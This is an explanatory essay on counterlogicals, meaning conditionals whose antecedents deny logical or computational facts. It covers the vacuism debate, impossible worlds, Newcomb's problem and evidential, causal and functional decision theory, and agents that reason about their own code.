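# Counterlogicals: asking how the world would differ if a logical or computational fact were otherwise

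## What is a counterlogical, and why is it hard to evaluate?

A counterlogical is a "what if" whose supposition contradicts a fact of logic, mathematics or computation. A program two lines long is enough to raise one:

```
def f(x):
    return x + 2
```

Suppose a program adds 2 to its input, and later code multiplies the result by a price to calculate a bill. Given the input 3, the program returns 5. What would have happened to the bill if the program had returned 10? It seems better to answer that the bill would have doubled than that it would have halved, yet 3 + 2 could not have equaled 10 under any circumstances. Philosophers have disagreed since at least the 1950s about whether such questions have real answers. Decision theorists face them in practice because a program that compares its options has to work out what would follow from each, and which option it picks is itself a fact about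 what a program returns.

A counterfactual is an if-then sentence about what would happen if something untrue were true, such as "if Ann had struck this match, it would have lit". Philosophers often also include sentences whose if-part, the antecedent, may be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) includes "if Jones had ingested arsenic, he would have shown exactly these symptoms", which a doctor might offer as evidence that Jones did ingest it. A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose antecedent could not have been true in any sense. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles* gives the example "If water were hydrogen peroxide, life would not exist." An antecedent about travelling faster than light does not qualify, because it breaks only the laws of physics, which philosophers generally think could have been different. A counterlogical is a counterpossible that denies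 a logical, mathematical or computational fact, such as "if f(3) had been 10, the bill would have doubled."

Many philosophers use "counterlogical" more narrowly. Kocurek reserves it for logical impossibilities and classes a sentence about squaring the circle as "countermathematical". In *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, Kocurek and Jerzak provisionally define a counterlogical as a counterfactual whose antecedent is refuted by classical logic alone, as with "if France were both a monarchy and not a monarchy". They also discuss antecedents that deny a law of logic, such as the law that every statement is either true or not true. Decision theorists use the term more broadly. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) apply it to a program doing something that it provably does not do, which others call a "logical counterfactual" or just a "counterpossible". The broad sense is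 the useful one for programs, but the distinction still matters, because an argument that nobody can coherently suppose a law of logic to fail may not apply to supposing that a sum came out differently.

### Another input or another output

The counterlogical keeps the input at 3 and changes the output. This is different from changing the input. "If the input had been 8, f would have returned 10" is an ordinary counterfactual, since somebody could have typed 8, and running f on 8 is an ordinary computation.

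Two other substitutes would not change what the original function returns on 3. Editing the program to read x + 7 would make it return 10, but it would then be running a different function. A hardware fault could also produce a 10. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, mention a cosmic ray that strikes a calculator's circuits and changes the number on its display. Such a ray could make a screen show 10, but it could not make 3 + 2 equal 10. They treat the output of a fixed function on a fixed input as a logical necessity, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336.

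In ordinary speech, people switch between talking about a machine and talking about the function it computes without noticing. Kocurek relates a case from the philosopher Vander Laan, in which a graduate student writes a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The claim that if the program were to print "Contradiction!", Peano arithmetic would be consistent sounds false. Yet a machine can malfunction and print anything, so the antecedent is possible, and in a world where the machine merely malfunctioned, the axioms would still be consistent. The claim sounds false because listeners hold fixed that the machine works and runs the code the student wrote. With those two things held fixed, and assuming that the axioms are in fact consistent, the claim is a counterlogical.

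### What follows from f(3) = 10

The obvious way to find out what would be the case if f(3) were 10 is to assume it and deduce the consequences. Classical logic makes this useless, because from a contradiction it yields every statement whatever. Logicians call this the principle of explosion, and the derivation takes three lines:

1. f(3) = 10, and f(3) ≠ 10. (The supposition, together with the fact.)
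2. f(3) = 10, or pigs can fly. (From the first half of line 1: a true statement stays true when one adds "or" and anything else.)
3. Pigs can fly. (From line 2 and the second half of line 1, which rules out the other alternative.)

The argument works for any claim, not just the one about pigs. Arithmetic leads to much the same result without the step that uses "or". If 3 + 2 is both 5 and 10, then 5 = 10. Subtracting 5 from both sides gives 0 = 5, dividing by 5 gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by any number n gives 0 = n. Every number then equals every other, so the bill equals twice its amount, half its amount and zero, and a calculation of which choice is best can return any answer.

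The philosopher David Lewis thought it reasonable to respond to an impossible antecedent with a shrug ("anything you like would be true!"), and vacuism is the corresponding doctrine that every counterpossible is trivially true. But people don't treat these sentences that way. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, the hypothesis that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If P equalled NP, much of the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. That conditional looks sound, and it seems that it would remain sound even after someone proved that P ≠ NP. By explosion, though, "if P equalled NP, cryptography would be perfectly safe" would then be just as derivable. Explosion shows that deduction cannot separate the good conditionals from the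 bad ones, but it leaves open whether something else can.

Supposing that f(3) = 10 is harder than supposing that Ann struck the match, though even the match needs some care. To conclude that it would have lit, we keep the oxygen, the dry air and the laws of chemistry, and give up the fact that it stayed unlit. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1947 how difficult it is to say which facts we may keep without already relying on other counterfactuals. Still, there are many possible situations in which Ann strikes the match, and the difficulty is choosing among them. There is no possible situation in which f(3) = 10, because the code, the input and the rules of addition jointly imply that the answer is 5. We have to give up one of these, and what else follows depends on how we do it. For example, f(4) would be 11 if the code were changed to add 7, 6 if the sum 3 + 2 were a lone exception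 in an otherwise normal arithmetic, and 12 if f somehow doubled its usual result. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would be violated if a program output something other than what it does output, and how the violation would affect other statements. They acknowledge that these questions may have no meaning.

### "If it turns out that" and "if it had been that"

Mathematicians often reason from false statements without obvious harm. They assume an unproved conjecture, draw conclusions from it, and sometimes learn years later that it was false. Yudkowsky and Soares find this somewhat encouraging, as a sign that people can reason about impossibilities. How encouraging it is depends on the difference between asking what follows if a conjecture is true and asking what would follow if it were true.

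The standard illustration, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is about President Kennedy's assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is plainly true, because somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a much bolder claim, and false if Oswald acted alone. Linguists call the first sentence indicative and the second subjunctive. Speakers evaluate an indicative conditional by adding the if-clause to what they already believe and working out what follows, whereas for a subjunctive they depart from the actual facts and consider how things would have gone.

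A mathematical example needs a statement whose status has changed, and a recent one is VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. VP is, roughly, the class of polynomials that one can compute using a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. VNP is a class that also includes the permanent of a square table of numbers, which has the same formula as the determinant but with the minus signs changed to plus signs. According to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post "VP ≠ VNP" (Computational Complexity, November 2026), Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that the two classes differ, which shows that the number of operations the permanent requires outgrows every fixed power of the problem's size. P versus NP itself is still open, and in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026),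 Fortnow bets against a proof any time soon.

In October 2026 a mathematician could say, "If it turns out that VP = VNP, then there is a quick way to compute the permanent." The antecedent was still an open possibility, and anyone could assign it a probability. That sentence now sounds wrong, as indicatives do once the speaker has denied their antecedents. "If VP had equalled VNP, there would have been a quick way to compute the permanent" still sounds fine, and true. The refutation in November changed only what people knew, since VP = VNP was just as impossible in October. A speaker can use "if it turns out that" only with an antecedent they cannot yet rule out, whereas "if it had been that" has to make sense even after the antecedent is refuted. An impossible statement can therefore follow "if it turns out that" until someone refutes it.

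So the ease with which mathematicians handle open conjectures is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows skill with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements whose truth logic or computation already determines. It is less clear how much of that skill remains once the uncertainty is gone. Some seems to remain, because the sentence about the permanent still sounds better than one about flying pigs.

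### Conditioning and intervention

Probability theory has two operations that loosely correspond to the two kinds of "if", and decision theorists disagree about which should guide choice. A barometer illustrates the difference. When air pressure drops, the barometer's reading falls and a storm often follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* uses this example, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In an invented record of 100 days, the barometer reads low on 20 days, 16 of which bring a storm, and high on the other 80, 4 of which bring a storm.

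Conditioning means revising probabilities by treating a statement as learned. One throws away the days on which the statement is false and counts what remains:

P(storm | low) = P(storm and low) / P(low) = 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8.

A person who glances at the wall and sees a low reading should expect a storm with probability 0.8. Now suppose that the same person opens the case and pushes the needle down with a finger. This is an intervention. Soares and Fallenstein describe the procedure, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs (diagrams with a node for each variable and arrows running from causes to effects). Find the node for the variable in question, cut the arrows that lead into it from its causes, set its value by hand, and let the change travel along the arrows that lead out. In this graph no arrow leads from the needle to the storm. The chance of a storm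 therefore stays where it was before anybody looked, at 20 days in 100:

P(storm | do(low)) = P(storm) = 0.2.

The "do" marks the intervention. Conditioning on the needle keeps all of its correlation with the weather, whereas intervening on it keeps only the correlation that comes from the needle affecting the weather, and here there is none.

### Newcomb's problem

In evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent conditions on each act and chooses the one whose performance would be the best news. In causal decision theory (CDT), the agent instead treats each act as an intervention and chooses the one that would bring about the best results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the difference as whether an outcome's probability depends on the option causally, as in CDT, or merely evidentially, as in EDT. The two theories usually agree. In 1969, the philosopher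 Robert Nozick published the best-known case in which they disagree.

In Newcomb's problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, a person may take both of two boxes or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already set up box B and left. She put $1,000,000 in it if she predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

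| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An evidential decision theorist conditions on each act. Taking one box is strong evidence that box B is full, and taking both is strong evidence that it is empty:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

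So EDT favours one box, by a wide margin. A causal decision theorist intervenes on the act, and since nothing the person does now can alter what the predictor did earlier, the probability that box B is full is some fixed number p in both calculations:

- One box: p × $1,000,000.
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking both boxes comes out exactly $1,000 ahead of taking one, for every value of p. But the predictor foresees this reasoning, so people who follow it usually get $1,000. Defenders of CDT answer that the problem is rigged to reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor pays for a predicted choice, however the person reaches it, so anyone who predictably takes one box can get the reward.

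Although one-boxers get rich, conditioning is a poor general method for making decisions, because an agent who used it would also leave a barometer alone for fear of storms. In the smoking lesion problem, due to Brian Skyrms, a lesion in the arteries gives people both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Someone who smokes probably has the lesion, so an agent following EDT would give up a harmless pleasure. An agent following CDT would smoke, which most people regard as the right choice. In a simpler example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent chooses between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, we should guess that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 in the actual circumstances, she would just have been poorer.

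### An agent that knows its own code

The figure of $990,000 assumes that the agent gives taking one box a probability above zero, since one cannot condition on something with zero probability. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a follower of EDT who is already certain of taking both boxes cannot work out what taking one box is worth, and so takes both. Such certainty would be strange in a person, but a program may reach it simply by calculation.

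The function f could be an agent whose input is everything it has observed and whose output is an action. If the agent is deterministic, the same observations always produce the same action. Determinism alone is not a great obstacle to asking what would have happened otherwise, since one can imagine a slightly different past that led to a different action. But an agent that knows both its code and its observations has enough information to determine its output. Changing the observations only gives the output for another input, like f(8), and changing the code gives a different program. Jessica Taylor's *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes a robot in this position. It takes action X, later simulates its own source code on the observations it had at the time, and finds that the code outputs X. The robot remembers feeling free to take Y, but if it had taken Y with the same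 code and observations, a fixed computation would have had a different output.

Demski and Garrabrant contrast an agent that is part of the world it acts on with someone playing a video game. To the player, the game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, and asking what another button would do means asking about another input. The agent has no such function, because its choice is itself a fact about the world. For example, an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill may have worked out that it will take the $10, and so assigns probability 0 to taking the $5. If it uses conditioning to compute what taking the $5 would have brought, it must divide the probability of taking the $5 and getting some result by the probability of taking the $5, which gives 0/0 and is undefined.

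If an agent is slightly uncertain about what it will do, it no longer has to condition on an event of probability zero, but conditioning still answers the wrong question. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had scrambled its circuits. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent is damaged and would pay a lot to be reset, so the best action can look worse than the poor one. This calculation correctly describes what the agent would learn about itself from finding that it had taken the best action, but it gives little information about what that action would achieve.

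An intervention avoids the division because it sets the action directly, without using the action's probability. But cutting the action off from its causes means supposing that the agent's body does one thing while its code, on the same observations, returns another, much as the broken screen shows 10 while 3 + 2 remains 5. This may be harmless where nobody else is running the code, but it isn't in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor simulates the agent perfectly, the contents of box B depend on what the code returns, so a CDT agent that considers taking one box while the prediction stays at two is considering a combination that cannot occur. To keep the prediction consistent with the action, as functional decision theory (FDT) does, we have to suppose that the code itself returned something else.

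This problem can arise without a predictor. To take the $10 because ten is more than five, an agent has to compare the two bills, so it must assign a value to taking the $5. If the agent knows its code and what it has observed, then "on these observations, this code returns *take the $5*" is, for the agent, the same kind of statement as f(3) = 10.

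## Are all counterlogicals trivially true?

According to the most widely used theory of counterfactuals, "if f(3) had been 10, the bill would have doubled" and "if f(3) had been 10, the bill would have halved" are both true, as is every other sentence that begins "if f(3) had been 10". Some philosophers accept this result and explain why it looks wrong, while others think the theory should be revised.

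### The closest worlds

Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) developed the theory, which relies on possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could have been. "If A had been the case, B would have been the case" is true if B is true in all the closest worlds where A is true, meaning those that otherwise differ least from ours. Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, give the example of a train that ran late after a snowfall. The train would have been on time without the snow if it is on time in the closest worlds where no snow fell. A snowless world where the driver also went on strike doesn't count, because it differs from ours more than it needs to.

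If A is impossible, there are no worlds where A is true, so B is trivially true in all the closest A-worlds, just as all the unicorns in a stable are asleep if the stable has no unicorns. The rule therefore makes every counterpossible true, whatever its second half is. The view that every counterpossible is true is called vacuism. Non-vacuists hold that some are true and others false.

The standard counterexample comes from the philosopher Daniel Nolan. Squaring the circle means constructing, with ruler and compass alone, a square of the same area as a given circle. Thomas Hobbes thought he had done it, but nobody can. Consider two sentences:

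- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the Andes would have cared.
- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the Andes would not have cared.

The second seems true and the first false, since the children would never have heard about it. On the Lewis–Stalnaker rule both are true.

### The case for vacuism

Timothy Williamson is the leading defender of vacuism. In *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, he admits that the temptation to deny the first sentence is strong, but argues that a good theory should override it. The simplest argument for vacuism relies on the hard-to-reject principle that if A could not hold without B, then if A held, B would hold. For example, cats could not be purple without being coloured, so if cats were purple, they would be coloured. But an impossible A could not hold at all, so it could not hold without B, whatever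 B is. The principle then makes every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent true, as vacuism claims.

Lewis had a separate argument for antecedents that contradict themselves. It needs only two assumptions, that if A were so, A would be so, and that anything that follows logically from what would be so would be so too. If A is a contradiction, everything follows from it, so if A were so, everything would be so. As Williamson points out, one could accept this and still think some counterpossibles are false, provided their antecedents are logically consistent. The sentence about water being hydrogen peroxide could then be an ordinary, informative conditional. It's less clear where f(3) = 10 would fall, because refuting it requires the code and the axioms of arithmetic as well as logic.

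Berto and colleagues respond by restricting deduction inside suppositions. If it were always allowed, any contradiction would counterfactually imply any other. For example, it would be true that if 2 both were and were not equal to 3, it would be raining and not raining. They think this is plainly wrong. Their own theory adds impossible worlds, which represent how things could not be, and places them all further away than any possible world. Evaluating an ordinary counterfactual about snow or matches therefore never involves impossible worlds, and all the usual rules of inference apply. Some of the rules fail only when the antecedent is impossible. Williamson finds this suspicious, and asks how speakers could have ended up with a conditional that behaves so differently in the rare cases where its antecedent is impossible.

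Counterpossibles could still be useful if vacuism is true. Vacuism makes "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" true, and critics have objected that Andrew Wiles could then have used this sentence to shorten his proof of the theorem. Williamson replies that a proof may use only what mathematicians have already established, and nobody could have established that sentence without first proving the theorem. Similarly, suppose someone discussing English politics says that Hobbes would have become Lord Chancellor if he had squared the circle. On the vacuist view, the remark is true but misleading, because it suggests a political connection. This is a reasonable account of conversation, but it doesn't help an agent compare actions. An agent that chooses by looking for a true conditional with a good result will find one for every action it has proved it won't take.

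### Two names for one planet

Williamson's argument from substitution uses Hesperus and Phosphorus, old names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. If a rocket would have hit Hesperus had it continued on its course, it would also have hit Phosphorus. We can swap the names because the sentence is about the planet, whatever it is called. Now take "If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus", whose second half repeats the first. Replacing "Hesperus" with "Phosphorus" in the second half gives "If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus." Berto and colleagues accept the original sentence and reject the altered one, so they have to say that the swap can turn a truth into a falsehood.

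Williamson argues that this creates a dilemma. If swapping fails only when the antecedent is impossible, counterfactuals have an "implausibly hybrid semantics", behaving like talk about planets when the antecedent is possible and like talk about people's beliefs when it is impossible. If swapping also fails when the antecedent is possible, there ought to be convincing examples, and he knows of none.

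Berto and colleagues choose the first option and deny that it is implausible. The inference about the rocket works because the rocket could have continued on its course, and names are interchangeable when the supposition is possible. A sentence's truth can also depend on which name it uses without the sentence being about names. Kocurek draws the same distinction, holding that the two Hesperus sentences are about a heavenly body even if their truth depends on which name appears in them.

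The same problem comes up for programs. "f(3)" and "5" are two expressions for one number. If we could always swap them, then supposing that f(3) is 10 would mean supposing that 5 is 10, which was the first step towards the collapse of arithmetic. To get a useful answer about f, we therefore have to block the swap and accept that what follows from a supposition depends on how we express it.

### Are the intuitions mistaken?

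Williamson also tries to undermine the intuitions directly. Suppose someone, asked for 5 + 7, answers 11. It seems true that if 5 + 7 were 13, they would have got the sum wrong, and false that they would have got it right. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he argues that these judgments are mistaken on reflection. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps 0 would be 1. The number of right answers the person gave was 0, so it would have been 1, and they would have got the sum right.

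Berto and colleagues object that the two arguments rely on different assumptions. To conclude that the answer was wrong, we need to keep only the question, the answer 11 and the fact that 11 isn't 13. The longer argument also relies on the rule that reducing one of the numbers being added by 1 reduces the sum by 1, and someone who supposes that 5 + 7 is 13 has good reason to give up that rule. Which facts we keep depends on the conversation. In a proof that there is no largest prime, a mathematician may say that if p were the largest, p! + 1 would be prime. (p! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to p, so none of those numbers except 1 divides p! + 1.) The mathematician has to keep the rest of arithmetic, because the point of the proof is to find the contradiction.

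Kocurek thinks this account needs independent evidence that context works this way, and that vacuists need to explain when mathematicians may assert a vacuous truth. A further difficulty arises when the supposition is part of a calculation, as when an agent compares the $5 with the $10. The calculation has no conversational context to settle which facts to keep, so its designer has to specify them.

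Williamson explains the intuitions mainly by a heuristic people use. Once they accept "if A were so, B would be so", they reject "if A were so, B would not be so". This is sound whenever A is possible. When A is impossible, both conditionals are true, so people who accept that the children would not have cared wrongly reject the sentence that says they would. People make a similar mistake with "every". "Every golden mountain is a valley" sounds false, but logicians count it as true because there are no golden mountains.

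To test this explanation, Berto and colleagues offer some less familiar pairs. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" seems true, and so does "If it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining." The heuristic should have made us reject one of them. But it seems false that if it were raining and not raining it would be Tuesday, and equally false that it would not be Tuesday. The heuristic can't explain that either, since it leads us to reject one member of a pair only after we accept the other. Berto and colleagues think that people judge the Hobbes sentence more directly, by imagining that he squared the circle in secret and noticing that the children don't care. The comparison with golden mountains works only if there are no circumstances in which an impossible antecedent holds, which non-vacuists deny. According to Kocurek, Williamson answers the rain example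 by saying that people can overrule their heuristics when they see a problem. Kocurek remarks that this makes it hard to say what would count as evidence against the theory.

Torza (2026), in *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, finds a different fault and repairs it without giving up vacuism. Williamson holds that people assess a counterfactual by supposing its antecedent and then judging its consequent. He also holds that a statement is necessary if it would be true whatever else were the case. Together with the rule about rejecting one of each pair, these claims imply that people would deny that any necessary truth is necessary. For example, to find out whether Hesperus is necessarily Phosphorus, one would have to check whether it would still be Phosphorus under every supposition, including the supposition that it isn't. Under that supposition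 one accepts that it isn't Phosphorus, so by the rule one rejects the claim that it is, and concludes that the identity could have failed.

Torza proposes weakening the rule so that people reject one of two inconsistent statements only when the supposition is consistent. The weaker rule fits the first rain example, where we accept both conditionals. It also means that assessing counterfactuals by supposition need not give wrong answers about impossible antecedents, even if vacuism is true. But it gives vacuists less help with the Hobbes example. People reject the sentence about the children caring, and if that sentence is true, vacuists still have to explain why people get it wrong.

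Kocurek judges the overall dispute inconclusive, and that seems fair. Berto and colleagues have shown that one can reject vacuism without changing the logic of ordinary counterfactuals, so rejecting it means giving up less than Williamson suggests. But they haven't shown how to tell which facts still hold under a given impossible supposition, and the verdicts they want depend on this.

### If the halting problem were decidable

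Examples from established mathematics might carry more weight than intuitions about Hobbes. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, finds such examples in computability theory, the study of which problems a program can solve. A problem is decidable if some program gives the correct yes-or-no answer to every instance in a finite time. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. No program can decide it. If one could, we could write a second program that uses the first to check whether it will itself stop, then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Either way, the first program's answer would be wrong.

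Computability theorists nevertheless ask what else they could decide if they could decide this. Two conditionals seem to have different answers:

- If the halting problem were decidable, the validity problem would be decidable. (True.)
- If the halting problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would be decidable. (False.)

The validity problem asks whether a sentence of standard logic is true however one interprets its non-logical words. Every such sentence has a proof, as Kurt Gödel showed, and a program can search through all possible proofs one by one, stopping if it finds a proof of the sentence in question. The search stops exactly when the sentence is valid. Anyone who could decide the halting problem could therefore decide validity, by asking whether the search will stop. (Jenny's own examples begin with "if the validity problem were decidable", but this makes no difference, since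 each of the two problems is decidable given the answers to the other.)

The method does not extend to arithmetical truth, that is, to which sentences about whole numbers are true. Take the sentence "beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2". For any particular number, we could ask whether a search for a pair beyond it will stop. But there are infinitely many numbers to check, and a program that checked them all would need answers to halting questions as it ran. The answers we have cover only programs that run without such help. Computability theorists have proved that no other method works for all arithmetical sentences.

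They make such results exact with an oracle, an imaginary device that holds the correct answer to every instance of one problem. An oracle machine is an ordinary program that can consult the device any number of times. Problem A is "Turing reducible" to problem B if some oracle machine with an oracle for B solves every instance of A. Validity is Turing reducible to the halting problem, but arithmetical truth is not.

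Jenny notes that textbooks introduce reducibility with counterfactuals, such as Martin Davis's question "If we could solve P, what else could we solve?" If vacuism were correct and reducibility meant what these counterfactuals say, every undecidable problem would be reducible to every other, and the field would have nothing to study. Jenny recommends "philosophical humility", which means giving up a philosophical theory that has this consequence for an established science.

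The obvious vacuist reply is that theorists mean only the statement about oracles. That statement says there is a program that turns one set of answers into another. It supposes nothing impossible, since a being who knew which programs halt could supply the answers without having an algorithm for finding them. It also gives the right result for both conditionals, because the required program exists for validity but not for arithmetical truth.

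Jenny considers this reply and objects that it gets the order of explanation wrong. Hartley Rogers's textbook compares Turing reducibility with a stricter definition, under which the machine must fix all its questions in advance, and prefers Turing reducibility because the stricter one excludes a case that intuitively belongs. Rogers must already have understood reducibility to make the comparison, and he explains the intuitive notion with a conditional about having a method. In *The Counterpossibles of Science Versus the Science of Counterpossibles*, Dohrn takes no side on vacuism in general but thinks this shows less than Jenny supposes. The intuition can sort the cases correctly even if the conditional that expresses it is not literally false where it seems false. It requires only an argument from answers to one problem to answers to another, and whether the first problem is decidable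 never comes up in that argument. Dohrn also cites a complaint by Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne that none of the conditionals Jenny wants to count as false comes from a mathematician's own writing.

The antecedents may also not be impossible in the relevant sense. In *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Chow (2016) accepts that facts about precisely defined objects such as Turing machines may be necessary, but thinks this is much less certain for facts about the informal notion of an algorithm. Writing "decidable by a Turing machine" in the antecedent avoids the problem, because the antecedent is then a plain mathematical falsehood.

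The oracle statement is enough for the theorems, so the mathematics alone does not refute vacuism. The remaining disagreement is about what the textbook sentences mean. The paraphrase works by replacing an impossible supposition, that an algorithm exists, with a possible one, that somebody has the answers. Similarly, for the bill, we can ask what the later code would calculate if someone gave it a 10, instead of supposing that f(3) is 10. We can do this because we know which piece of code receives the number. It is harder to see what to substitute, and where, if a predictor elsewhere has also worked out f(3).

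### Biologists and fractional rabbits

McLoone, Grützner and Stuart (2023), in *Counterpossibles in science*, tested how working scientists judge such sentences. Their 86 participants were biologists or people with graduate training in biology, whom they recruited through universities and social media. The survey presented the logistic equation, a standard model of population growth:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

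Here N is the size of the population, r is its natural growth rate and K is the number of animals the habitat can support. Growth slows as N approaches K. The equation treats N as a continuous quantity, so a population that fits it exactly must at times contain a fractional number of living rabbits. Participants read an explanation of the difference between breaking the laws of nature and being impossible in the strictest sense, and said which, if either, applied to fractional rabbits. They then judged two conditionals in a fixed order. The first was that if some rabbits satisfied the equation's assumptions, their number would eventually equal K, and the second was that such rabbits would eventually go extinct.

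Of the 76 people who gave a verdict on the first sentence, 51 (67%) called it true. Of the 68 who gave one on the second sentence, 54 (79%) called it false. Those who explained their answers usually appealed to the mathematics, and nobody gave the impossibility of the antecedent as a reason for calling either sentence true. Verdicts on the second sentence did not differ significantly between people who thought fractional rabbits strictly impossible and people who thought them possible, although a sample of 68 could easily miss a modest difference.

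McLoone and colleagues treat "true" as the correct answer to the first conditional and attribute many of the dissenting answers to mathematical mistakes. But some dissenters said that the population approaches K and never reaches it, which is correct for the exact solution when the population starts below K. This may explain why participants with doctorates rejected the sentence more often than the others. McLoone and colleagues' error affects the scoring more than the main finding, since these biologists were also working out what the equation implies.

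About half of those who answered the question about possibility (35 of 69) thought fractional rabbits were possible in the strictest sense, so for them the sentences were not counterpossibles. For the rest, only the verdict of "false" on the second sentence conflicts with vacuism. Williamson's heuristic predicts that verdict, because people who have worked out that the rabbits would survive reject the claim that they would die out. McLoone and colleagues accept that the heuristic may describe what participants did, but deny that a judgement based on correct mathematics could be an error. A vacuist can reply that the mathematics was correct but the last step, from "they would survive" to "it is false that they would die out", was a mistake.

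We learn even less about counterlogicals from the experiment. Fractional rabbits may be impossible, but the logistic equation is consistent, so a biologist who follows the mathematics will never derive both survival and extinction. McLoone and colleagues rely on this consistency. Their account uses impossible worlds in which logic and mathematics hold as usual, and they say that it offers no guidance on antecedents that violate either. Someone who supposed that f(3) = 10 and followed the mathematics could derive that the bill had doubled, that it had halved and that it had vanished.

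A theory that distinguishes these answers needs a connection between antecedent and consequent that is narrower than logical implication. Iacona (2026), in *On the Thorny Question of Impossible Antecedents*, starts from the idea that "if A, then C" is true when A is incompatible with not-C. If "incompatible" only means that the two can't both be true, an impossible antecedent is incompatible with everything, so every conditional that has one is true, as vacuism holds. Iacona argues that a suitable definition of compatibility makes some of these conditionals true and others false while keeping classical truth values. In the bill example, f(3) = 10 would have to be incompatible with the bill staying the same but compatible with it not having halved.

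## What could make one counterlogical true and another false?

"If 7 + 5 were 13, this calculator would display 13" sounds right, and "it would display 40" sounds wrong. But there is also a case for 12, because the calculator's wires and switches would presumably work as they do now, so it would display 12 and that answer would be wrong. Anyone who rejects vacuism needs a theory that rules out 40 and explains how to treat 12 and 13. Philosophers have developed two main theories. One adds worlds in which 7 + 5 is 13, and the other keeps the original worlds but lets the words change their meaning.

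### Adding impossible worlds

The Lewis–Stalnaker rule looks for the closest possible worlds where the antecedent is true, but there is no possible world where 7 + 5 equals 13. In 1997 Daniel Nolan proposed adding impossible worlds, at least one for every impossibility. Kocurek notes that most metaphysicians treat worlds as abstract objects, such as sets of sentences. This makes impossible worlds easier to accept, because a set can contain "7 + 5 = 13" as easily as "snow is black". On the resulting account, which Bjerring states in *On Counterpossibles*, "If A were so, C would be so" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than every world with A but without C. This is Lewis's rule for ordinary counterfactuals, extended to impossible worlds.

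The new rule easily gives the right answer in the Hobbes example. Among the worlds where he secretly squares the circle, the ones where sick children in the Andes neither hear of it nor care are closer to ours than the ones where they do.

For the calculator, we have to compare two impossible worlds where 7 + 5 is 13, one where the screen shows 13 and one where it shows 12. The world with 12 on the screen matches ours in every physical detail, and differs only in the sum and in the calculator being wrong. The world with 13 on the screen differs physically from ours, but preserves the general truth that this calculator gives correct answers. The calculator would display 12 if closeness means having few differences, and 13 if it means keeping reliable connections intact. The truth condition takes closeness as given, so we can't use it to choose between these meanings.

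Ordinary counterfactuals have a milder form of this problem. Schoonen (2016), in *Thinking the Impossible*, discusses "If Edinburgh were in Italy, it would rain less in Edinburgh." This is false if we imagine Italy's borders stretching to Scotland, and true if we imagine the city moving south. We can usually tell from context which one the speaker means. Closeness therefore depends on context for ordinary counterfactuals too, so this dependence is no special objection to impossible worlds. But we know what each Edinburgh scenario contains, and it is much less clear what else is true in a world where 7 + 5 is 13.

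### Is every possible world closer than every impossible one?

Nolan discussed a constraint called the Strangeness of Impossibility, under which any possible world is closer to ours than any impossible world. As he put it, "[t]he heavens will fall before (correct) logic fails us." Berto and colleagues rely on this ordering to keep impossible worlds out of everyday reasoning about snow and matches.

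The principle implies that necessary truths remain true whenever we suppose something possible. Suppose a calculator displayed 13 when someone entered 7 + 5. A faulty screen could cause this, so we consider only possible worlds, and in all of them 7 + 5 is 12. This seems the right answer if the screen is broken.

The principle seems to give the wrong result for Vander Laan's program, which searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. The program could print "Contradiction!" by malfunctioning, so under the principle we consider worlds where it malfunctions. The claim that the axioms would be consistent if the program printed this then comes out true, although it sounds false. Kocurek presents the case as a possible counterexample, because we seem to prefer an impossible world where the machine works to a possible one where it fails.

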